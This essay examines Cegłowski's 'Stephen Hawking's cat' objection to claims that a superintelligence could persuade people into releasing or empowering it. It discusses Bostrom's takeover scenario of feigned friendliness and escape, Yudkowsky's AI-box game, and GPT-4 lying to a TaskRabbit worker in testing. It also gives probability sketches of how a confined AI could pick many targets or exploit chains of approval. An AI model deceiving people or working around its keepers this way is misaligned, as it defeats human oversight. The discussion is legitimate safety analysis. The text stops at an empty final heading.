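# Cegłowski's Argument from Stephen Hawking's Cat

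## Claims about persuasive machines before 2016

The argument from Stephen Hawking's cat is an objection to the idea that a machine much more intelligent than people could talk them into doing what it wanted. Maciej Cegłowski, a Polish-American web developer, owner of the bookmarking service Pinboard and frequent critic of the technology industry, made the argument in a talk at the Web Camp Zagreb conference on 29 October 2016. He published the text on his site, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). He pointed out that Hawking could not persuade an unwilling cat to get into its carrier, and that an artificial intelligence (AI) might do no better with people.

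Cegłowski was answering writers who worry about superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all areas of thought. Several of them had argued that such a mind would be dangerous even if it had no body and owned nothing, because it could work through people. Their arguments involve persuasion, manipulation and control, which are easy to confuse. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, without force. It becomes manipulation when it works by deceiving someone or exploiting a weakness rather than by giving good reasons. Control is broader and means reliably getting another being to do what one wants by any means, including persuasion, payment, training and force.

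### Bostrom's case

Cegłowski's main target was *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. It starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that if people can use their intelligence to build an intelligent machine, then a sufficiently intelligent machine can build a better one, which can build a better one still.

*Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 guide for an online reading group, summarises the four stages of Bostrom's takeover scenario. First, researchers build a "seed" AI that gets steadily better at improving itself. The AI then becomes the main source of its own improvements and quickly passes human level. Next, it prepares in secret by working out a long-term plan, pretending to be friendly and, if necessary, escaping from human control. Finally, it acts in the open, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove the opposition.

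Persuasion matters most during the secret preparation, when the machine would probably be a program on a server with no body and people would still own the laboratories, factories and bank accounts. Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take over: amplifying its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it preferred.

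Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, so a machine with the charm of the best human salesman would fall well short. But the AI would not need to start out socially skilled, because strong skills in AI research might allow it to build social abilities. The scenario does not depend on persuasion alone, because Bostrom also lists hacking as a way to escape human control and to steal money and hardware.

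Cegłowski reduced the book to six premises: thinking minds exist; the brain is ordinary matter; many kinds of mind are possible, including far smarter ones; computers still have a lot of room to improve; an artificial mind would run at the speed of electronics; and it would want to improve itself. Persuasion appears only in the conclusion, where the superintelligence uses "devious modeling of what our emotions and intellect are like" to get people to give it access to factories, synthesise DNA for it or connect it to the Internet. The cat argument is meant to block this step. Someone could accept all six premises and still doubt that the machine would succeed in persuading people.

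### A moderate claim and a strong one

These writers did not all attribute the same persuasive power to a superintelligence, and the cat example is a much better objection to some of their claims than to others.

The moderate claim is that a superintelligence would persuade far better than people do. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defended it in *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a lay introduction loosely adapted from Bostrom's book. He saw no reason to expect an AI to resemble a nerdy human, brilliant with technology but clueless in company, as people tend to imagine. Persuading people is a different skill from proving theorems, but it is still a skill, and a mind far beyond the human level might equal or surpass the "charming sociopaths" who win followers without normal human emotions. He offered Hitler as a lower bound on the harm that a superintelligent persuader could do.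 But Hitler also had a party, a police force and an army, so his career is poor evidence of what talk can do by itself.

Bostrom used a more modest comparison in a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* Engineers might keep an AI on a computer with no network connection, but human hackers already get past such barriers by "social engineering", which means tricking the people who have access. Bostrom was sure that somewhere, as he spoke, an employee was giving her account details to a caller who claimed to be from the IT department. If ordinary criminals can do this, then "we should not be confident" that a superintelligence could not. He went further when he predicted that "sooner or later, it will out", but even this prediction does not require the AI to be irresistibly persuasive, because he also had in mind escape routes such as software bugs, improvised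 radio signals and a useful-looking blueprint with a hidden side effect.

The strong claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. On a web page from 2002, he argued that a mind that thinks both faster and better than a human can probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". He called this a very strong claim. It covers the hardest case, a person who knows what the machine is after and has firmly decided to refuse.

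Without its "probably", the strong claim would be disproved by one person who could resist anything a superintelligence typed. The moderate claim could still be true if thousands of people refused, because an AI that talks to many people may need only a few of them to agree. The example of a cat that will not get into a carrier, whatever anyone says to it, is therefore a more natural reply to Yudkowsky than to Alexander.

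Critics sometimes read Bostrom's book as making an even stronger claim. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected to the assumption that great intelligence brings "virtual omnipotence". On his reading, there was essentially no limit to what the machine in Bostrom's scenarios could do. It would quickly develop incomparable abilities to manipulate people psychologically, and would outsmart eight billion people who objected to being enslaved. Davis doubted that more intelligence must mean correspondingly more power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis suggested that it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, where the elephant has a far bigger brain but does not control the mouse.

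MIRI replied in February 2015, in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, that Bostrom never says intelligence can be infinite or can produce omnipotence. It argued that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though human power is plainly limited, and that an AI would need only an advantage of that kind. The correction is fair, but Davis had some excuse, because a machine with several abilities that each exceed those of the whole of civilisation would be close to all-powerful from a human point of view. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a forum post by a reader who broadly sided with Bostrom, found no significant misrepresentation in Davis's review.

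The chimpanzee comparison supports the view that a more intelligent species can end up in control of a less intelligent one, but it leaves open whether persuasion would play any part. Humans gained control over chimpanzees through tools, numbers and planning, not persuasion.

MIRI's answer to the elephant is more relevant to conversation. Bostrom had estimated that hardware at least a million times faster than the brain is physically possible. At that speed, a machine could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour, or roughly a year's worth in the half-minute a person takes to type a reply. Davis responded that running faster only saves time, since a slower machine could eventually do the same work. In a live conversation, however, the person has little time to think. Even a year of thought might not produce a sentence that moves the listener. That depends on how much the machine knows about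 the listener and on whether such a sentence exists.

### The AI-box game

Yudkowsky made a rough attempt to test the strong claim. The dispute began with a common suggestion for keeping AI safe: build the machine on sealed hardware and let it communicate only with its programmers until they are sure of it. Yudkowsky replied that no amount of computer security would help, because the machine would talk its keepers into releasing it. "Humans are not secure," he wrote. (Bostrom used nearly the same words twelve years later. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review of his book, quotes him as saying that "human beings are not secure systems".) People who liked the sealed box answered that they could simply say no, and could not imagine anything that would change their minds.

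In the AI-box game, one person plays a confined AI and tries, by text alone, to persuade another, the gatekeeper, to release it. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI and to pay the gatekeeper a small sum if he failed.

The players talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours. The person playing the AI may promise the gatekeeper anything within the story, such as a cure for cancer, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The release has to be voluntary. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" does not count, and neither does getting him to accept a dangerous blueprint or open a limited Internet connection, though either might be enough for a real AI. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but he may use good or bad logic, step out of character, or flatly refuse. Afterwards neither player may reveal anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

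Some of these rules make the AI's task harder. A real AI might try to persuade a night janitor with a mobile phone, as Yudkowsky noted, whereas the AI in the game has to persuade the one person whose job is to refuse. Other rules help the AI. The gatekeeper cannot walk away, consult his friends or threaten to destroy the hardware, and if he tests the imaginary cancer cure, the AI player decides the result. Yudkowsky wrote down most of the rules after the first two games, for which the players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. He said he had followed the AI's side of the rules in both games.

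He won those two games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and against David McFadzean in July for $20. People later offered him much larger sums, once $5,000, if he could persuade them to let him out. He played three more games on similar terms, won the first, lost the next two and then stopped.

The results do count against the view that text could never persuade someone who had resolved to keep the box shut, since it persuaded some people who had. The argument goes that if a human could do this, a superintelligence could surely do it more often. This is the best case for taking the game seriously, and it has some force.

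It is still a long way from the strong claim. No superintelligence took part, and five games would be too few to establish even Yudkowsky's success rate. The gatekeepers knew that they were guarding a man at a keyboard and that letting him out would harm nobody. They also came from a small circle of people who enjoyed arguing about such things. The worst problem is that nobody else can read the transcripts, so outsiders cannot tell whether a gatekeeper gave in to a brilliant argument, to emotional pressure or to the feeling that a release would make for a better story. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret because he did not want sceptics to read the winning lines and announce that those lines would never have worked on them. Hal Finney, a reader of the page, suggested interviewing each gatekeeper in public beforehand, which would at least have shown how firm their resolve was. Yudkowsky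 himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The two losses are just as hard to interpret. They came in games with serious money at stake, which suggests that people are harder to persuade when they would lose something by giving in. But a gatekeeper who stands to lose thousands of dollars has a reason to refuse that is unrelated to the AI in the story. In a real case, the person at the terminal might fear a catastrophe but also badly want the cure. The losses do show that some people can listen to a skilled human persuader for two hours or more and still refuse. Controlled experiments on how well AI systems persuade people came much later.

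### Hawking's own warning

On 1 May 2014, two months before Bostrom's book came out, Hawking signed an article in The Independent with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They were responding to *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a superintelligent machine, and warned that dismissing such machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history.

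Like Bostrom, Hawking and colleagues started from Good's self-improving machines. They imagined machines that could beat the financial markets, invent more than human scientists do, build weapons too advanced for people to understand, and get their way by "out-manipulating human leaders". Manipulation is one of four items in this list, and they presented it as something one can imagine, without predicting it or explaining how it would work. The wording fits the moderate claim, because a machine could out-manipulate human leaders without being able to take over the mind of anyone who reads its messages. Their larger concern was control. They wrote that the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

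They also complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem. They named the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge as one of these institutes, and a notice from the University of Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) lists Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as members of the centre's advisory board. Early in the Zagreb talk, Cegłowski named Hawking and Elon Musk among the people who found Bostrom's argument persuasive. He made his argument about Hawking's cat some minutes later.

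## The argument in the 2016 talk

Cegłowski attacked the case for superintelligence in two ways, which he illustrated with a story about visitors in funny robes who want you to join their movement before a UFO arrives. On the "inside view", you weigh their arguments on the merits. On the "outside view", you notice the robes, the remote compound and the habit of speaking in unison, and conclude that they are a cult, however good their arguments sound. The text on Idle Words contains eleven inside arguments, and Hawking's cat is the second.

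Just before the argument from Stephen Hawking's cat, Cegłowski complained that "general intelligence" can mean skill at designing AI, an understanding of human behaviour, fluency in language or several other things. He particularly distrusted the idea that intelligence works like the speed of a computer chip, so that a smart enough mind could emulate any lesser one "no matter how different their mental architecture".

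### Hawking and the carrier

Cegłowski imagined Hawking, whom motor neurone disease had left almost completely paralysed, trying to get his cat into its carrier. He granted that Hawking knows a lot about cats, can model this one's behaviour in his head, and can work out ways to persuade it. If the cat does not want to go in, there is still nothing Hawking can do. Bostrom thought his machine could use its skill in AI research to acquire social skills. Cegłowski's answer is that Hawking would fail even if he had devoted his career to feline motivation instead of theoretical physics.

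Cegłowski expected some of his audience to think that choosing a disabled man was offensive, or that it was cheating, since an able-bodied owner would just pick the cat up. He replied that an early AI would have no body either. It would be "sitting on a server somewhere" and "would have to talk to people to get what it wants". The reply is good as far as hands and legs are concerned, because Bostrom's machine has neither during its secret preparation. But the real Hawking had assistants who could have picked up the cat at his request, so the story works only if he and the cat are alone.

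The argument can be set out in six steps:

1. Hawking is far more intelligent than his cat and could know as much about cats as anyone.
2. He cannot use force, so he can influence the cat only by communicating with it.
3. If the cat does not want to enter the carrier, nothing he communicates will get it in.
4. So a huge advantage in intelligence, even with expert knowledge of the listener, does not guarantee persuasion.
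5. An early superintelligence would also have no body and would have to work by talking to people.
6. So its advantage in intelligence would not guarantee that it could get people to do what it wanted.

Cegłowski's argument shows only that greater intelligence does not guarantee that a machine could persuade people. To show that the machine would probably fail, he would also have to show that people resemble the cat in whatever makes it so hard to persuade.

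### Understanding a mind and having power over it

The passage contains two separate doubts. One is that understanding a mind may not give you power over it. A doctor can know exactly why a patient keeps smoking and still fail to get him to stop. Hawking might have a perfect model of his cat and learn from it only that nothing he can do will work. This directly answers the claim that a machine could control people by modelling their emotions.

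The other doubt is whether a vastly smarter mind could model people at all. Cegłowski said that if the gap is big enough, there is "no guarantee" that an entity could think like a human, any more than people can think like a cat. The story does not illustrate this, since the Hawking in it understands his cat well. Readers have tended to treat the two doubts as one. In MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), Matthew Graves summed up the argument by writing that Hawking "isn't overpoweringly good at predicting a cat's behavior", though Cegłowski had said that Hawking could model it. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) connected the cat to the complaint about definitions, using it to illustrate that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale.

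The doubt about modelling is the weaker of the two, partly because Cegłowski undercut it later in the same talk. He argued that an AI, like a child, would need long contact with the world, that the first one would have only humans to interact with, and that people would have to babysit it for decades. A machine raised that way would surely know people better than Hawking knows cats.

A mind can also influence another mind without thinking like it. *AGI Analogies* describes a cat that breaks a vow because some low-level part of its brain has to chase a laser pointer's dot. This would look like magic to another cat, since no cat would think of building a laser. A superintelligence might find something similar that works on people. Nobody has shown that people have such a reliable weakness, but the example makes it risky to infer safety from the size of the gap between two minds.

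### Einstein's cat and the emus

Cegłowski's next example, which he called a stronger version of the argument, was Einstein's cat. Einstein, he said, was "a burly, muscular fellow", so this example does not depend on the lack of a body. If the cat did not want to go into the carrier, Einstein would have to resort to brute force, which "has nothing to do with intelligence", and the cat might do pretty well in the fight. Even an AI with a body, then, might struggle to get people to do what it wants.

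This example covers a case that Hawking's cat leaves open, but it is less convincing. People put cats into carriers every day, usually against their will. It is also hard to separate brute force from intelligence here, since the carrier is itself a clever device, a light box with a door that a cat cannot unlatch. In June 2026, readers discussing the Idle Words text on the programmers' forum Hacker News argued about this distinction. One pointed out that people can get even a tiger into a carrier by drugging its food, which depends on knowing that tranquillisers exist. Another replied that all such methods are brute force. When the first reader asked what would not count, a third suggested learning to talk to the cat and reasoning with it until it went in willingly.

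The Einstein example fails if "brute force" means muscle, because Einstein has other options. If it means every method except talking, the example shows only that nobody can reason with a cat, which the Hawking example had already shown.

Cegłowski then used emus to extend the argument from a single owner to an army. As he told it, Australians decided in the 1930s to massacre emus to help struggling farmers, and sent soldiers in fast pickup trucks with machine guns on the back. The emus "adopted basic guerrilla tactics", avoided pitched battles, scattered into the landscape and won. Einstein had only his own strength, but the army failed even with numbers, vehicles and guns.

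The emu campaign did not involve persuasion, so by this point the argument had shifted from persuasion to control. That makes the claim broader and easier to attack. Hardly anyone has ever persuaded a cat to get into a carrier, but people have often beaten animals by force and planning, so one lost campaign looks like an exception.

### What a single failure proves

Hawking's cat is a counterexample to the claim that enough intelligence always persuades. A defender of the claim can reply that Hawking was not intelligent enough, and that a greater mind would have found the right chirp or gesture. Nobody can rule that out, but given the example, anyone who believes it has the burden of saying what that chirp or gesture would be.

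The cat example has no bearing on the claim that more intelligent persuaders do better. Testing that claim would mean having persuaders of different intelligence try to persuade the same listeners, then counting their successes. A listener whom nobody can persuade reveals no difference between them, because they all fail. The example also doesn't refute the claim that intelligence usually wins, because "usually" allows for some failures. Refuting that would take a record of many contests, and Cegłowski offered three, which he picked because the cleverer side does badly.

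*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, makes a similar point about AI systems. If their abilities are very uneven, even the most capable ones will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and such errors do not by themselves show a lack of outstanding general intelligence. But excellent performance on one type of task, such as an IQ test, does not show broad ability either. This helps Cegłowski's argument, because nobody can assume that a machine brilliant at engineering would also be brilliant at persuasion.

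Among the claims made before 2016, Yudkowsky's strong claim about taking over a human mind through a text-only terminal is the most vulnerable to the cat argument. *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011), a LessWrong forum post, had already used cats against it. The post pointed out that if "transhuman" means anything smarter than a human, then humans are "transcats", yet this does not enable a human to take over a cat's mind, least of all through a "cat-communication-compatible terminal". This argument is narrower than Cegłowski's and better targeted, since it attacks only the step from "smarter" to "able to take over". Yudkowsky could keep his "probably", but he would need a further reason for it.

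The argument does little to weaken the moderate claim that a superintelligence would persuade far better than people do. A machine could have Bostrom's superpower of social manipulation and still fail to persuade a great many people. It might not even need a superpower to gain power. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could choose one or more human proxies and help them take over a nation, as powerful people in history have done without AI, though it would probably have quicker routes. An AI that relied on proxies could ignore anyone who, like Hawking's cat, would not cooperate.

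### How people differ from cats

Whether the AI would fail depends on how closely a person facing it resembles a cat facing Hawking. Some of the differences clearly help the AI. It shares a language with its listeners, so it can explain, promise, flatter and lie, while Hawking cannot even tell his cat that the vet will make it feel better. The AI may be able to offer money, which is no use to a cat. People also act on abstract reasons, as when they sign contracts, join causes or take risks now for a cure in ten years. A cat cannot follow such appeals, so it cannot be persuaded or misled by them.

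The same abilities give people defences that cats lack. People can warn each other, as Hawking had done in his newspaper article about AI two years before the talk. They can also stop listening, or ask for a second opinion, which hinders a liar who needs to keep his victim isolated.

Yudkowsky's rules for the AI-box game did not let the player guarding the AI consult anyone else or walk away. This was reasonable because he wanted to test whether talk could persuade someone who listened, but a real laboratory would not have to follow those rules. He also suggested a version with a committee, in which any member could free the AI but was authorized to do so only if all the members agreed. The AI could speak to each member in secret, and the members could report these conversations to one another, truthfully or falsely. That would be closer to a real laboratory because it would involve more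 people, whom the AI could exploit but who could also raise the alarm. Yudkowsky said he did not have time to run this version.

Whole societies may defend themselves in a similar way. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of a conversation with a friend who thought the world is "reactive". The friend argued that people adapt to new tricks and push back, whereas a computer can be fine one minute and controlled by a hacker the next. Cegłowski similarly expected the technology industry's own scheming to provoke a backlash from people "who don't like to be manipulated". But people can push back only against what they notice. Bostrom's machine pretends to be friendly and hides its plan, and few people ask for a second opinion on a routine request from a useful assistant.

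### "An incredibly persuadable person"

Cegłowski's remarks about how easily he is persuaded are in tension with his example of the stubborn cat. In his twenties he lived in Vermont, and he often drove home from evening flights through dark forest while listening to Art Bell, a radio host who interviewed conspiracy theorists. Sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He said this taught him that "I am an incredibly persuadable person", and that AI scenarios gave him the same feeling. He added that many believers in superintelligence are "freakishly smart" and "can argue you into the ground". He also joked that an AI might use its "powers of hyperpersuasion" only to get people to bring it brownies.

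Before he brought up the cat, Cegłowski had given some evidence for the moderate claim that intelligence helps with persuasion. A guest on late-night radio can make a grown man fear abduction, and very smart people are especially hard to beat in an argument.

Cegłowski resisted the argument by using an idea from Scott Alexander, "epistemic learned helplessness", which means distrusting arguments that one cannot refute. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), Alexander recalled reading *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky, and finding it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He escaped this cycle by reading other crackpots, who were almost as convincing but contradicted one another, so at least some of them had to be wrong. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided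 to side with the professors. If someone tells him a brilliant new theory of the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but "totally refuse" to change his mind.

Alexander defended this as correct reasoning about probability. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, a convincing argument should change the odds of a claim as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of hearing such an argument if the claim is true ÷ chance of hearing one if it is false)

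Suppose a claim starts at odds of 1 to 99, and the speaker could make a convincing case nine times out of ten whether it was true or false. The fraction is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, so his case leaves the odds at 1 to 99.

This gives Cegłowski a better argument than the cat does. If a superintelligence could argue equally well for anything, its arguments would be worthless as evidence, and its listeners would be right to ignore them. This point also removes much of the tension in the talk, because someone can lose every argument and still decline to act.

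But listeners would have to know what kind of speaker they were facing and stick to their policy under pressure. Some of Yudkowsky's gatekeepers firmly resolved to refuse and then gave in. Alexander also described the habit mainly as a defence against beliefs that sound "weird", so an ordinary-sounding request might get past it.

Alexander did not recommend the habit for everything, and he still trusted his own reason on most subjects. He thought that people who never develop the habit are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but that they are also the only ones who can work out that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. A reader commenting as celandine13 objected that judging strange claims is not that hard. When AI confused her, for example, she read papers and textbooks and talked to friends who did research on it. Graves, in his reply for MIRI, likewise held that once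 you have heard someone's arguments, you need not give much weight to whether they look like a crank.

### The cat as an example to follow

Cegłowski returned to the cat at the end of the talk and drew a lesson for his web conference audience: "don't let the geniuses running your industry talk you into anything". He was now warning about persuasion by people rather than by machines. Earlier he had accused believers in AI of behaving like the machine they feared and of treating Bostrom's six superpowers as a checklist. His favourite example was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator.

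This gives the parable a second meaning. In the argument against Bostrom, Cegłowski uses the cat's refusal, a fact about cats, as evidence that intelligence has limits. The closing line presents the refusal as something people should copy, advice they would not need if geniuses were already unable to persuade them. The advice makes sense if people can refuse but often fail to. That is more plausible than people being as immovable as the cat, and it fits what Cegłowski said about Art Bell.

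Copying the cat has a drawback, however. Owners often put a cat in its carrier to take it to the vet, and the cat cannot tell good reasons for going in from bad ones. Similarly, a person who never lets a genius talk him into anything will reject good advice along with the bad, including Hawking's own warning about AI, if Hawking was right.

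## Replies from AI-risk writers since 2017

MIRI published Graves's reply on 13 January 2017, eleven weeks after the talk. MIRI (2017) described it in a newsletter as his first piece as a staff writer. One copy of MIRI's page instead gives the author as Matthew Gray. Graves answered all 22 of Cegłowski's arguments in order. In response to the cat and emu examples, he mostly discussed control and said much less about whether a machine could change anyone's mind.

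### Acting without a body

Graves first argued that a program without a robot body would not be stuck in its server farm, because "in the modern economy, an internet connection is enough." A program can trade stocks, open an email account, turn text into speech and telephone someone, rent computers in the cloud and copy itself onto them. It can also hire freelancers or permanent staff. If it needed to get a cat into a carrier, it could pay someone through TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs.

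Graves's list is a good answer to Cegłowski's claim on Idle Words that an AI on a server would be "lacking agency in the world" and so would have to persuade people. Several items on the list involve no people at all. Others involve people who hardly need persuading, since someone who does odd jobs for a living can accept another one without changing his mind about anything.

However, the reply assumes that the machine is already online. In Cegłowski's summary of Bostrom, the machine persuades someone to give it an Internet connection and then hacks its way onwards. A machine on a computer with no Internet connection could not reach TaskRabbit and would still have to persuade one of its keepers. This limitation matters less than it did in 2016, because companies now routinely connect their AI systems to the Internet.

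Graves also changed what the cat stands for. In Cegłowski's story, it represents people who do not want to cooperate with the machine, whereas Graves treats it as a chore that a willing person does. His example therefore shows how a machine could get physical work done, but not how it could make an unwilling person cooperate.

Six years later, an AI did get help from a TaskRabbit worker. OpenAI described the episode in its March 2023 system card, or safety report, for GPT-4. Testers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wanted to see whether the model could acquire resources and avoid being shut down. GPT-4 messaged a worker for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

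The model manipulated the worker by lying, but the lie was a simple one. The episode suggests that a machine can get small jobs done by strangers who do not know what they are working for. It is weak evidence of anything more, because the testers helped the model use the website and, according to the same system card, GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources on its own. Companies have since begun to sell AI agents, which are programs that can operate a web browser and carry out a series of steps on their own. An agent can act in the world without persuading anyone, though it still depends on accounts, payments and computers that people can cut off.

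### Training a cat

Graves answered the Einstein's cat argument in one line, saying that nobody needs force if they have time for operant conditioning (training an animal by rewarding or punishing what it does). Cat owners and vets have tried this with some success.

dvm360's *Carrier Training Cats for Veterinary Visits*, an article in a veterinary trade magazine, describes a controlled trial in Austria with 22 cats that lived at the University of Veterinary Medicine in Vienna. Each cat first took a ten-minute car ride in a hard plastic carrier to a mock clinic, where a researcher examined it. Over the next six weeks, the researchers used rewards to train half of the cats in seven stages. Each of these 11 cats had 28 sessions of about eight minutes, or less than four hours in total. Three finished all seven stages and the others reached the sixth or seventh.

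All 22 cats then repeated the trip. Both groups were calmer than before, but the trained cats showed significantly less stress and their examinations were shorter. All 11 trained cats accepted treats, compared with 4 of the 11 untrained ones. The researchers also recorded how readily the cats went into the carrier, but dvm360 reports benefits only for the journey and the examination.

*Investigating the effect a single dose of cannabidiol has*, a study of a calming drug, provides more direct evidence. It involved 40 cats at the Waltham Petcare Science Institute in England, all of which had learned to enter a carrier on cue before the experiment began. Because researchers had picked these cats for a study, they do not show what proportion of pet cats could learn this. For owners, *Tools for the Approach of Fear, Anxiety, and Stress*, a veterinary review, recommends leaving the carrier open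 near the cat's favourite resting places with a little food inside. A cat that sees the carrier only before appointments may learn to dread it.

Cegłowski was right that nobody can talk a cat into a carrier, but it was misleading to say that a career spent studying feline motivation would not have helped Hawking. An expert would know to start training the cat with food six weeks before the appointment. Hawking would have needed an assistant or a machine to put the food down, but he would not have needed to overpower the cat, because the training would have changed what it wanted by then.

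Conditioning requires time, repeated contact and control over something the learner wants. The researchers in Vienna had all three. A newly built AI that spoke to a few suspicious engineers might have none of them, but an assistant that thousands of people rely on every day would have plenty of contact and would control how good its help was. If it worked slightly better whenever its keepers gave it more access, they might form a habit of giving it more. This is speculative, and people have an advantage over cats because they can notice the pattern and ask whether the assistant is training them.

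Graves himself put more weight on the fact that "humans aren't cats", which makes it easier to persuade, hire or blackmail a person through a text channel than to persuade a cat. That is true, but it doesn't show that people are easy to persuade. Hiring and blackmail are more interesting because both can work on someone who distrusts the speaker. A man who believes nothing the machine tells him may still take its money, or give in when it threatens to publish his private messages. Alexander's habit of ignoring brilliant arguments would not protect against either tactic, because it is a rule about what to believe.

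### What happened to the emus

Cegłowski's account of the emu campaign is funnier than what actually happened, but not very accurate. In November 1932 the Australian army sent Major G. P. W. Meredith to the Campion district of Western Australia, where about 20,000 emus were eating and trampling the wheat. He had two soldiers, two Lewis light machine guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition, not the fleet of armed pickups Cegłowski describes. The soldiers once mounted a gun on a truck, but it could not catch the birds, and the ride was so rough that the gunner never fired.

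The first attempt lasted six days and used 2,500 rounds. Estimates of the number of emus killed range from 50 to 500. The defence minister withdrew the soldiers after the press mocked the operation, then sent them back a few days later. By early December they were killing about 100 birds a week. Meredith claimed 986 kills with 9,860 rounds, a ratio of exactly ten rounds per bird, which makes the figure suspect. Even if it is correct, the soldiers killed only about 5% of the emus.

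The army did fail, as Cegłowski said, but the farmers kept fighting the emus. The government turned down later requests for soldiers and relied on a bounty scheme it had started in 1923. In six months of 1934, hunters claimed 57,034 bounties, almost 58 times Meredith's total. Fences to keep the birds out also became popular.

This later history supports Graves's reply to the emu argument, that repeated encounters favour "the more intelligent and adaptive party". His own examples were rats and mosquitoes. People used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. Scientists have developed a method that could in principle wipe out a mosquito species. They give males a gene that makes them father only sons, who inherit the gene and do the same. Females become rarer with each generation until there are too few to sustain the population.

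The bounties also fit his point about TaskRabbit. The government did much better against the emus by paying people to shoot them than by sending a major with machine guns.

Still, emus, rats and mosquitoes are all doing fine as species, and Graves conceded that human dominance over other animals is imperfect. A more serious problem is that his argument depends on repeated encounters. The army could try again because the emus had no way to punish it for failing. People who caught an AI attempting to take control could shut it down, and they would study what happened before building another. This is why Bostrom's machine hides its plans until it is confident of winning. Graves's principle does not predict who would win the first encounter between humans and an AI.

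None of these examples involves persuasion. Graves's wider case does not depend on it either, because he could accept that clever talkers often fail to persuade and still hold the five beliefs he listed at the end of his reply. He said that giving up any one of them would make him much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. He believed that an agent can grow more powerful without growing kinder; that more computing ability leads to more power, other things being equal; that it can also contribute to rapid self-improvement; that companies have strong incentives to build autonomous agents; and that a problem solver without empathy would be easier to build than one with it.

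### Influence that does not look like an attack

In *AGI Analogies*, the programmer Lawrence Kesteloot criticized people's idea of a superintelligence's influence as too narrow, instead of looking for ways around persuasion. In his analogy, cats chasing a laser dot are helpless partly because they "won't even see it as an attack".

His other example is the cow. If you wanted a rich person to house, feed and protect your family, you might appeal to his reason, emotions or vanity, and he could prepare for all of these. Cows got people to feed and house them by being delicious, which nobody thinks to defend against. Kesteloot therefore thought the keeper of a confined AI might simply find himself wanting to let it out. He expected that the AI would not bother to offer a cure for cancer, because a suspicious keeper might see through the offer.

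Kesteloot's laser pointer is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Cegłowski's cat is beyond outside influence, because it gets a cat to move without force or the cat's agreement. But Kesteloot also said that imagining the specific method an AI would use is impossible by definition, which makes his argument very hard to test. People learned that cats chase small moving lights by watching them do it. A machine looking for the human equivalent would probably have to try things out on people, and some of its failures would be visible.

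The cow is a strange model of success, since farmers control cows and eat them, but it is a realistic example of how to get resources without asking. Companies already spend heavily on chips and electricity for AI systems because the systems are useful, and no AI had to persuade them to do so.

### Choosing whom to ask

The cat argument concerns one listener, whom Hawking cannot exchange for a more obliging cat. An AI with an Internet connection could try many people. Suppose that it asks 500 people for something and each has only a 1% chance of agreeing. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is:

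1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993, or 99.3%

A persuader that fails 99 times out of 100 is still almost certain to persuade somebody if it tries enough people. With 69 attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is slightly better than even.

The chance of release is much lower if several people have to agree. Suppose releasing the AI requires the consent of five people, each with a 10% chance of giving it. The chance that all five agree is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. This protection works only if nobody can act alone. If the rules require five signatures but any one of the five could release the AI by plugging in a cable, the chance that at least one gives in is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

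These figures all assume that people respond independently, but real people talk to one another. Suppose that each of the 500 has a 1% chance of agreeing and a 5% chance of raising an alarm that ends the attempt. The AI then succeeds only if someone agrees before anyone raises the alarm, which has a probability of 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.05), or about 17%. Approaching more people barely improves the AI's chances, so a workplace where people report odd requests is much safer than one where they just delete them.

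Decisions can also be linked because people are alike. The 1% might mean that one person in a hundred is gullible, in which case asking more people helps. But it might mean a 1% chance that a trick works on everybody, in which case 500 attempts are no better than one.

Contact among the five keepers can help the AI. If each has an independent 10% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is 1 in 100,000. If the chance for each keeper after the first is instead 50%, because trusted colleagues have already signed, the combined chance rises to 1 in 160. Communication protects a group when its members pass on suspicions rather than approval.

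### Takeover without exceptional persuasion

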